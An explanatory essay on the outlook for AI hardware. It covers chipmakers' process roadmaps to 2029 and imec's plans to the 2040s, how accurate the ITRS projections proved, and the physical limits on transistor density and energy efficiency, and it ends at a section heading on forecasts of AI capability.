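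Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The slower quarters could also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Continuing the trend requires much larger budgets. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that, if past trends continued, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Better chips alone don't reduce that demand for power if budgets keep rising, because each generation of chips has used roughly as many watts per dollar as the last.

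Growth in training compute would also slow more if budgets stopped growing than if chips stopped improving in performance per dollar. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises about 3,100-fold in five years. If performance per dollar stopped improving but budgets kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would still rise about 525-fold. If budgets stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving by 43% to 49% a year, it would rise only six- or sevenfold, and its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to almost two years.

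## What do chip roadmaps promise?

AI chips gained much of their speed from specialised circuits and lower precision, but neither can add much more. Further progress will depend more on new manufacturing processes and on putting more silicon into each product. Chipmakers and research institutes publish roadmaps for both. The roadmaps imply that transistor density will double every seven to twelve years and that the area of silicon in the largest products will grow much faster.

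### TSMC's plan to 2029

The table combines the plans TSMC (2026) announced in April with details from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The A in the names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. N2P is an improved version of N2.

| Process | Production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
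| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07 to 1.10-fold (whole chip) |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02 to 1.03-fold (logic) |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.23-fold (logic), 1.2-fold (whole chip) |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | no figure | no figure | 1.06-fold (logic) |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | higher | lower | higher |

TSMC now plans separately for two groups of customers. Makers of phones and PCs get a small improvement every year, often one that lets them reuse an existing design, as with N2U and A13. Makers of AI and other data-centre chips get a larger step every two years, with A16 and then A12.

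All five processes use gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC introduced with N2. A transistor's gate controls the current in a channel. In the previous type, the FinFET, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Designers can also choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power.

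A16 and A12 add backside power delivery. In most chips, power and signals share the wiring above the transistors. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that power may have to cross 15 or more layers of metal, losing energy in each. Backside delivery brings power in from underneath, which shortens the path and leaves more room for signal wires. TSMC's version is harder to make than Intel's but saves more space because it connects directly to the transistors.

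TSMC originally planned A16 for 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said the process would still be ready that year, but that volume production depended on customers and would begin in 2027. In late November, IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reported that volume production would start around the end of 2026 and that the first chips would appear about a year later. Zhang's explanation is plausible because A16 requires extra design work and mainly benefits large, power-hungry chips, so it has few potential buyers. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer. Whether or not Zhang's explanation is right, a forecaster interested in what people can buy should date A16 to late 2027.

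### From promised gains to growth rates

N2 entered mass production in late 2025, about three years before A14 is due. If logic density rises 1.23-fold in that time, its doubling time is 3 × 0.693 / ln 1.23, or about ten years. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Step | Gain | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 to A14, logic density | 1.23-fold | 3 years | 10 years |
| N2 to A14, whole-chip density | 1.2-fold | 3 years | 11 years |
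| A14 to A13, logic density | 1.06-fold | 1 year | 12 years |
| N2 to A14, energy efficiency | 1.33 to 1.43-fold | 3 years | 6 to 7 years |

A14 is a full new generation, so under the ITRS definition of a node it should double density, but it provides about three-tenths of a doubling. TSMC's plans no longer follow the doubling pattern, though they are still consistent with slow exponential growth. A14's gain in whole-chip density is slightly larger than N2's three years earlier, so the roadmap shows neither a recovery nor a further slowdown.

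SRAM density should improve more than it has recently. According to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, TSMC expects A14 to hold about 48 megabits of SRAM per square millimetre, 28% more than N2. The two previous steps brought gains of only 6% and 11%. If N2's memory cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, the more likely of the two published figures, even a square millimetre filled entirely with cells would hold only 47.6 megabits, so TSMC would have to shrink the cell, which it has not done since N5.

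The memory figure also helps explain the gain for whole chips. TSMC's typical chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. If logic becomes 1.23 times as dense, SRAM becomes 1.28 times as dense, and analog circuits do not shrink, the chip shrinks to 84% of its old area. Its density therefore rises 1.19-fold, close to the 1.2-fold gain TSMC has announced.

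Density rates leave out power savings, which matter more to data centres that are short of electricity. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC promises a 2.3-fold gain in the energy efficiency of data-centre logic between N3P, which went into production in 2025, and A12 in 2029. Efficiency would then grow by 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 years, compared with growth of about a third a year for recent AI chips. The promised gain includes improvements in chip design, so manufacturing alone will contribute less.

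The rates also don't show the more frequent releases between generations. A company that skips A14 in 2028 can still get a small improvement from N2U without redesigning its product. Variants like N2U make progress smoother but not faster over a whole generation, because the N2-to-A14 comparison already covers the three years in which they appear.

The published gains do not include prices. Transistors will get cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises by less than about 20% from N2 to A14.

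### High-NA EUV lithography

The most advanced chip factories print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The smallest detail a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. Current EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and can print details as small as 13 nanometres. High-NA machines, which only ASML makes, have an NA of 0.55, which lowers the limit to 13 × 0.33/0.55, or about 8 nanometres.

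A factory can print finer patterns with current machines by exposing the same layer several times. A high-NA EUV machine can replace those exposures with one, so whether it saves money depends on the cost of the extra steps. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) gives the price of a machine as $380 million.

High-NA optics also shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, instead of the usual fourfold, so a mask of the same size covers only half the area on the chip. Manufacturers have to stitch two exposures together to print the largest dies. TSMC and ASML want to solve this with masks twice as wide. ASML (2026) gives targets of 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for production.

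TSMC does not plan to use High-NA for any process through 2029. Zhang said its engineers were still finding ways to shrink transistors with current machines, and called High-NA very expensive. In September 2026, TSMC said it planned to use High-NA in volume production from 2030. Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead* reports that Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM by 2028.

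Intel already sells some Panther Lake laptop processors with certain layers made using High-NA, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But Intel has also qualified older EUV machines for the same layers, with matching yields, so the new machines have not made these chips any denser. Intel has run more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, though TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* notes that this total includes research and machine tests.

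High-NA therefore matters little for density forecasts to 2029. After that, it may help manufacturers keep up the current pace, but these announcements give no reason to expect it to bring back a doubling every two years.

### Intel's 14A

Intel's rival to A14, called 14A, combines second-generation gate-all-around transistors with backside power. Pravda.ru's *Nvidia и Apple присматриваются* lists a 15–20% gain in speed over the previous process, or a 25–35% reduction in power, which is close to what TSMC promises for A14.

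Intel's schedule for 14A is less certain. TecnoAndroid's *Intel 14A anticipa la produzione a rischio al Q1 2027* (2026) describes how Intel's date for risk production, the first limited runs, moved from 2028 to the second half of 2027 and then, reportedly, to the first quarter of 2027. Listeners disagreed about whether Intel's chief executive had meant early 2027 or early 2028.

Intel reported a defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 and aimed for 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. Assuming the usual unit, defects per square centimetre, and defects that fall at random, the share of flawless chips is e^(−defect density × area). For a chip of one square centimetre, reaching the target would raise that share from 61% to between 82% and 90%. For an AI die of eight square centimetres, it would rise from 2% to between 20% and 45%. A process can therefore be ready for laptop chips well before it is ready for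 large AI processors. (Designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.)

The future of 14A also depended on business decisions. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) said that two deadlines would decide it. Tesla has since become the first confirmed customer, but Intel previously cancelled 20A, a process it had planned for 2024.

### imec's roadmap to the 2040s

Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing techniques with the leading chipmakers, publishes a much longer roadmap. The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring gates) and the height of a standard cell (the small block of transistors from which designers build logic) for each generation. Multiplying the two gives an area that is a rough guide to logic density.

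| Generation | Approximate year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.25 |

The gain from N2 to A14 nearly matches TSMC's figure. Density would rise 3.25-fold over the 12 years to 2038, doubling every seven years. The largest gain, 1.38-fold, would come in the last step, which is the hardest to predict.

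Gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, so all the density gains must come from shorter cells. Imec expects that shortening them will require a new type of transistor, the complementary FET (CFET), from about A7. Logic cells contain two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which today sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the same circuit fits in a shorter cell. Always Be Curious says Intel's experiments reduced the area of logic circuits by 30–50%.

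After A3, imec plans to replace the silicon in the channel because very thin silicon conducts poorly. Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* proposes two-dimensional materials, crystals made of layers about 0.7 nanometres thick that should conduct well even as a single layer. Always Be Curious dates the A2 generation to about 2041, while Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* gives 2043.

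Imec's dates have slipped. *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* (Tom's Hardware) covered an earlier version of its roadmap in which CFETs arrived in 2028. *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs* (Lapedus) described another version that had them in 2031, and the current date is 2033. *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* (Bits&Chips) also reported an earlier date for A2, 2036. If A3 slipped by five years, as CFETs did, it would arrive in 2043, and density would double every ten years, in line with TSMC's plans for this decade, instead of every seven.

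### Larger packages

Manufacturers can also put more silicon into a product without making transistors smaller. They mount several dies close together on a shared base, along with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC measures the size of these packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 850 square millimetres.

TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages. It plans to produce a 14-reticle version in 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks, and a 40-reticle system in 2029. Growing from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years would mean doubling every 18 months, and reaching 40 in three years would mean doubling about every year.

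Nvidia's Rubin has two dies, and a package with ten like them would hold about 1.7 trillion transistors. The number of transistors in a product could therefore keep growing quickly even if density stopped rising. But larger packages raise a product's total performance much more than its performance per dollar or per watt.

Moving data within a package uses less power than moving it between packages, because the signals travel shorter distances. TSMC also plans to put optical connections inside the package, where it says they will use half the power of plug-in versions on the circuit board.

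This growth cannot continue for long at the same rate. Forty reticles cover about 34,000 square millimetres, almost half of a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so one more doubling would use up the whole wafer. After that, manufacturers would have to use larger wafers, join several together or stack dies. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029.

The packaging dates are also uncertain. TSMC (2025) scheduled its wafer-sized system for 2027, but the 40-reticle version announced in 2026 is due in 2029. This suggests a two-year delay, unless TSMC plans to release a smaller version first.

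### Targets, commitments and forecasts

Most chip roadmaps contain only targets and commitments, though readers often treat them as forecasts. A target is a result that someone wants to achieve. A commitment is a promise that has serious consequences for whoever breaks it. A forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen, ideally with a range of error.

TSMC's plans for A14 are close to a commitment. *TSMC подготовила 1,4-нм техпроцесс A14 к проектированию чипов* (2026) reports that TSMC has prepared version 0.9 of the process design kit, the rules and models engineers need to design a chip. Customers will spend heavily on designs based on those rules, so they would notice if A14 were much less dense than promised. TSMC has less room to miss its density targets than its dates, as A16 showed.

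TSMC's plans for High-NA are less firm. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) calls them a commitment, but the joint announcement says only that TSMC "intends" to use the technology from 2030. Suppliers' expectations are even weaker evidence, because their customers make the decision. ASML, for example, had expected large-scale production with High-NA in 2027 and 2028, according to *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (TrendForce, 2026).

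Imec's roadmap is mostly a list of targets. The institute identifies techniques that could keep density growing and works with companies to develop them, but it does not sell chips and has no obligation to deliver a product in 2038. It also has an interest in showing that research can sustain progress. For example, imec expected manufacturers to begin using High-NA at A14, but TSMC decided not to.

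### How accurate the ITRS was

The ITRS is the best test of such long-range plans because enough time has passed to compare its projections with real chips. Engineers in international working groups set out what each future generation would require. Where they knew of no way to meet a requirement, they marked it in red. Kahng (2002) instead defines these "red bricks" as problems that need billions of dollars of research.

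| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 (US predecessor) | Features shrink to 0.7 times their size every three years | It took about two years |
| 2001 | Gates 9 nm long in 2016 | About 34 nm in phone chips that year |
| 2001 | Clock frequency doubles about every three years to 2010, then every five | Almost no growth after 2004 |
| 2015 | Gate-all-around transistors around 2019 | TSMC began mass production with them in late 2025 |
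| 2015 | Shrinking transistors stops making economic sense by 2021 | Denser processes followed, but progress slowed sharply |

The 1994 roadmap was too cautious, but later editions adopted the faster pace and became too optimistic. Semiconductor Digest reports that the 1999 edition forecast 25-nanometre gates in about 2013, and that the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2007. SemiWiki put the gates in phone chips at about 34 nanometres in 2016, so even the 2013 date was too early.

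The clock-frequency projection was the most damaging error for anyone forecasting computer performance. Frequency was projected to double every three years from 2001 to 2010 and every five years from then until 2016, which would have made processors 18 times as fast. Density kept growing even though gate length missed its projection by a factor of almost four, so a roadmap can be badly wrong about one dimension and still be roughly right about the trend that matters to buyers.

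The roadmap's warnings need the same care. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* recounts how the 1999 edition warned of a "Red Brick Wall" at around 100 nanometres that could block further shrinking by 2005. The next edition said it might come as early as 2003. Intel still introduced its 90-nanometre process in 2004, but leakage, one of the main problems behind the warning, helped end the growth in clock rates. The engineers had correctly identified a serious obstacle but could not say which measure of progress it would stop.

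The 2015 edition's forecast was right about the direction of change but too absolute. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) says the edition expected manufacturers to keep raising density by stacking transistors in layers. Manufacturers have instead kept shrinking their logic cells slowly, and imec now expects stacking to begin only in about 2033.

These errors went in both directions, so a forecaster cannot correct a roadmap by adding a fixed delay. But many of the projections extended the pace of the preceding years, which made them least reliable when that pace was about to change.

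### Why the industry ended the ITRS

The 2015 edition, published in 2016, was the last. Semiconductor Digest links the roadmap's end to the small number of companies still developing new manufacturing processes. With so few left, each could make its own arrangements with suppliers and had less reason to share its plans with rivals. The US trade association behind the roadmap also cited a lack of interest, according to Fudzilla's *Transistors will stop shrinking in five years* (2016).

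The roadmap had also become less useful to computer designers because, after Dennard scaling ended, progress depended more on how engineers combined processors, memory and connections. In 2016 the engineering association IEEE took over the working groups and started a broader successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

The IRDS looks 15 years ahead. The latest release in IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* is a 2025 update to the 2024 edition. The 2024 edition sets physical, electrical and reliability requirements for future logic and memory, and covers packaging and alternatives to today's transistors. Like the ITRS, the IRDS describes what continued progress would need. IEEE's *More Moore* (2022) carries a notice that the roadmap is for technology assessment only and disregards commercial considerations.

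A roadmap that leaves out cost is less useful as a forecast, because cost often decides when manufacturers stop shrinking a feature. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an early IRDS paper that projected gate pitch would level off at 24 nanometres. Imec now expects gate pitch to stay at 42 nanometres until the mid-2030s and to reach only 39 by 2038.

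## How close are the physical limits?

Chip roadmaps assume that engineers will overcome each known obstacle, but even if they do, physics limits how much they can gain. Some physical limits already affect chip design, while others are so distant that forecasters can ignore them for decades.

### Voltage, leakage and heat

A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier in the path of the electrons, but some electrons still get through. One reason is quantum tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a thin barrier, and this becomes exponentially more likely as the barrier gets thinner. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives the thickness of the insulating layer at a transistor's gate as about half a nanometre in 22 nm chips, so thin that a few missing atoms could change how the transistor performs.

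Leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The industry expected leakage to dominate power use by the late 2000s, but engineers largely solved the problem by changing the transistor's shape. The new transistors, called FinFETs, allow thicker insulating layers and give the gate better control of the current. A 2014 study put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use.

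Electrons can also leak over the barrier when heat gives them enough energy. Changing the transistor's shape does not stop this. The number of electrons with enough energy falls by a factor of e each time the barrier rises by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant (not the growth rate) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, kT corresponds to 25.9 millivolts on the gate. A tenfold drop in current therefore takes at least 25.9 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more, such as the 80 millivolts in the example from Horowitz and colleagues.

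This minimum keeps the supply voltage from falling much further. With billions of transistors on a chip, each one has to leak very little when off. Cutting the current 10,000-fold takes at least 240 millivolts, and the transistor needs extra voltage to carry enough current when on. One estimate that Ho and colleagues cite allows 0.5 volts in total, 0.2 to control leakage and 0.3 for speed. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve it, but that saving could not be repeated.

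Slower circuits can run at about 0.2 volts, which cuts switching energy 12-fold. Below that voltage, each operation takes so long that the extra leakage outweighs the saving. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues think correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain.

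Heat removal already limits chips as well. Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts and has a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. The B300 uses twice as much power on two dies of about that size, so it produces about the same heat per unit of area. If cooling does not improve, each square millimetre can perform more operations per second only if each operation uses less energy. Stacking dies makes cooling harder because the heat from several layers has to leave through the same surface.

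In 2014 Markov reported forecasts that designers would soon have to keep 99% of a chip switched off at any moment, a condition called dark silicon. AI chips have not had to keep nearly that much switched off, and their output per die has continued to rise.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. The argument has four steps:

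- A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy (a measure of disorder) is k·ln 2.
- Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was. That leaves one possible state, with an entropy of k·ln 1 = 0.
- Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k·ln 2.
- Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount requires heat of at least kT·ln 2.

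Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to Markov, experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching a gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum.

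Part of this gap is necessary for reliability. Heat can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. If the barrier were only kT·ln 2, that probability would be one half and the bit would be useless. A chip that makes 10²⁰ switches a second and is allowed about one error a day needs an error probability of about 10⁻²⁵ per switch, which requires a barrier of 58 kT, or 83 times Landauer's limit.

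Most of the rest comes from using higher voltages and charging wires. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and reading one from DRAM takes about eight times as much. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum for this energy, but ordinary chips lose it each time they charge and discharge a wire.

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a fully distinct state, where h is Planck's constant. For a gate that uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules, this is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. Transistors take around 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, about 60 million times as long, so heat and voltage will cause problems well before this limit matters. Markov cites two estimates based on fundamental bounds like this one. One would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 years, and the other for another 600.

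### A ceiling on energy efficiency

Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling for CMOS, the type of circuit in almost all processors. Their model adds the energy that each operation uses in transistors and in wires:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range of plausible best values for a 4-bit operation.

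| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Transistor switches | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch; the upper end allows for control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | The upper end is today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007 |
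| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the possible transistor spacing |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | At least one for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Low-voltage circuits and an industry projection |

Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the ceiling. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

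The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement is probably between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold. The central estimate may be optimistic, because the model mostly counts short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out much of the energy used to fetch data from memory.

Newer chips have moved only a little closer to the physical limit. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 1,400 watts, that is 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, which is 26% more than the H100 three years earlier but still below the limit by a factor of about 160. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) already listed Meta's MTIA chip slightly higher than the B300, at 2.1 × 10¹².

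NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin processors can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second, or 1.6 × 10¹² per joule for the whole site. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the processors' share of power in AI data centres at about 40%. If that share applies here, Rubin itself performs about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule and would have to improve by a factor of about 70 to reach the ceiling. If the processors used all the power, the factor would be about 180. These chips are all too far below the ceiling to test it.

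Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes Rubin 8.75 times as fast, whereas the assumption about precision implies 16 times. Chips may therefore have more room to improve at 4 bits than the 16-bit comparison suggests.

The ceiling on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If efficiency stopped improving and electricity prices stayed the same, even free chips would lower the total cost only 11-fold.

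### A forecast of when GPUs would stop improving

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to predict when graphics processors (GPUs) would stop getting faster. They studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained 95% of the variation in speed.

They projected transistor size and the number of cores forward until each reached a limit. Transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 nanometres, close to the size of a silicon atom, and about 3 nanometres. Designers could then still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, but only down to about 600,000, the lowest number in past GPUs. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second, excluding the special circuits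 for multiplying matrices.

The lower end of that range was too low. According to Epoch AI, AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in December 2023. The upper end is still untested.

The speed of Nvidia's chips on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has taken longer to double than the projected 2.7 years. The H100 performs 6.7 × 10¹³ of these operations a second, and Nvidia gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Rubin, about twice as many after four years. Rubin has two large dies and the H100 has one, so the speed per die hasn't increased. AI customers have little use for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so designers used the extra transistors for other things. Rubin's speed on 16-bit matrix operations is four times the H100's, so the slow growth in 32-bit speed doesn't show that the chips have reached a physical limit.

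A more serious problem is that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the names of manufacturing processes as a measure of transistor size. They found that the two had closely matched in the past, but the names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. The median of their distribution for the size limit is 1.5 nanometres. TSMC's A14 process, whose name stands for 1.4 nanometres, is due in 2028, when transistor gates will still be about 45 nanometres apart. Imec's A3 would pass even the 0.7-nanometre boundary in name, but its gates would be 39 nanometres apart. The forecast may therefore put the end of shrinking too early.

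The projected dates of 2027 to 2035 for GPUs to reach their limit could be too late, because the model has no separate limit for heat and assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their old pace. It also leaves out stacked chips, which could raise the final speed. The dates are best read as the result of extending the old trend to an assumed limit, not as evidence that GPUs will stop improving then.

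### How the form of growth sets the date

Suppose a technology can still improve by a factor of R, and T is once again its doubling time. It needs log2(R) doublings, so if growth is exponential, it reaches the limit after

T × log2(R) years.

A 200-fold gain (R = 200) takes 7.6 doublings. At T = 2.6 years, the measured doubling time for energy efficiency after 2000, those doublings take about 20 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022 gives 2042.

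The date of reaching the limit depends only weakly on the remaining factor, R, because R appears inside a logarithm. Raising R tenfold, to 2,000, adds 3.3 doublings, or 8.6 years. If R is between 40 and 1,000, the limit is about 14 to 26 years away. This weak dependence helps forecasting because physicists may know a limit only to within a factor of ten.

The time left before the limit depends much more on the doubling time than on R. If the doubling time were 5.2 years instead of 2.6, the limit would be 40 years away instead of 20. Raising R from 200 to 40,000 would cause the same delay. At the 40% annual growth that Epoch AI gives for AI hardware, the limit would arrive in about 16 years. At the H100-to-B300 pace for 16-bit operations, a doubling about every nine years, it would take almost 70.

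The same calculation works for density. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 essay, argues that transistors still have substantial room to improve. According to Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, it estimates that density could increase another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack circuits successfully. Density would reach those levels in 9 to 13 years if it doubled every two years, or in 43 to 66 years at the ten-year doubling time that TSMC's plans imply.

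These dates assume that growth continues at full speed and then stops abruptly. Growth is more likely to slow as the easier improvements run out. The table compares four forms of growth, all with a 200-fold improvement left and an initial doubling time of 2.6 years.

| Form of growth | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years | Years to half the limit | Years to 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
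| Superexponential, then a stop | 22-fold | 200-fold | 14 | 15 |
| Exponential, then a stop | 14-fold | 200-fold | 17 | 19 |
| Logistic | 14-fold | 103-fold | 20 | 28 |
| Slowing in proportion to the doublings left | 8-fold | 29-fold | 40 | 78 |

The superexponential row uses the earlier power function with λ = −0.1. The last row follows a Gompertz curve, whose growth rate has halved by the time half the doublings remain. Unlike the logistic curve, it slows noticeably from the start, so its gain after ten years is already much smaller.

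Both slowing curves approach the limit without ever reaching it, so a forecaster who uses one has to say what share of the limit counts as reaching it. A later date isn't necessarily better for someone who wants faster computers. The Gompertz curve takes 60 years longer than the exponential to reach 90% of the limit because there is less progress in every decade before that.

Estimating the ceiling from physics avoids having to fit it to early data, but it doesn't show which row to use. The doubling time lengthened from about 1.6 to 2.6 years around 2000, which is evidence against a constant growth rate. But Dennard scaling ended soon afterwards, so the slowdown may reflect one obstacle rather than a gradual approach to the ceiling.

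### Whether new technology can avoid the limits

Engineers have often got around limits that seemed firm, and Markov gives lithography as an example. Even with the best optics, 193-nanometre light should not be able to print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used it for processes down to 14 nanometres by distorting the masks to cancel the blurring and by printing patterns in several steps. Markov concludes that engineers can often avoid the limits of a particular technique, and that most limits from basic physics are too loose to matter yet.

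Getting around one limit doesn't necessarily restore the old rate of progress. FinFETs reduced leakage and let transistors keep shrinking, but voltages did not start falling again and clock rates did not resume their growth.

Specialised designs can improve chips without smaller transistors. Markov cites chips that made molecular simulations 100 times as fast and video decoding 500 times as efficient. AI chips have already made part of this gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still uses about ten times as many transistors for a 16-bit multiplication as the simplest circuit would. Their ceiling already assumes that designers can remove most of that overhead, so specialisation can bring chips closer to the ceiling but can't raise it.

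Chip designers can lower numerical precision only a few more times, and past reductions can make progress look faster than it was. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that mixing number formats in one trend nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

New materials could move some of the limits. Better insulation between wires could cut their capacitance by a factor of up to about four, but suitable materials are often too brittle for chipmaking. Transistors in which electrons tunnel through a barrier, rather than using thermal energy to cross over it, could in principle need less than 60 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. Ho and colleagues leave out several more radical options, such as storing information in electron spin, so their ceiling would not apply to those.

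Stacking circuits in three dimensions shortens the wires between them, but the speedup is limited. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach about t² units, and each can perform up to t operations, so together they perform at most about t³ operations. In a three-dimensional stack, the maximum is about t⁴. A calculation with 10¹² operations therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a stack. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits, and it applies whatever the transistors are made of.

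Reversible computing is the most direct way around Landauer's limit, which applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so its inputs usually can't be recovered from the output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the calculation backwards, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it. To benefit, the circuit must also recover the energy stored in its transistors and wires. Adiabatic circuits can do this by changing voltages gradually. Taking ten times as long over each change cuts the energy lost to about a tenth.

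Markov was sceptical that reversible computing would become practical. By 2014 researchers had built superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's limit at 4 kelvin, but these apparently did not scale up. Ordinary chips would also need major redesigns, because adiabatic circuits require signals to arrive at carefully matched times.

Slower circuits also raise hardware costs. If each chip ran at a tenth of its speed, a buyer would need ten chips to do the same work. In the H100 example, if the new chips cost the same, this would add $270,000 to the hardware bill to save about $2,700 of electricity. Reversible chips will become attractive for ordinary computing only if hardware gets much cheaper relative to electricity, or if buyers can't get more power at any reasonable price.

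## How does the form of growth change forecasts of AI capability?

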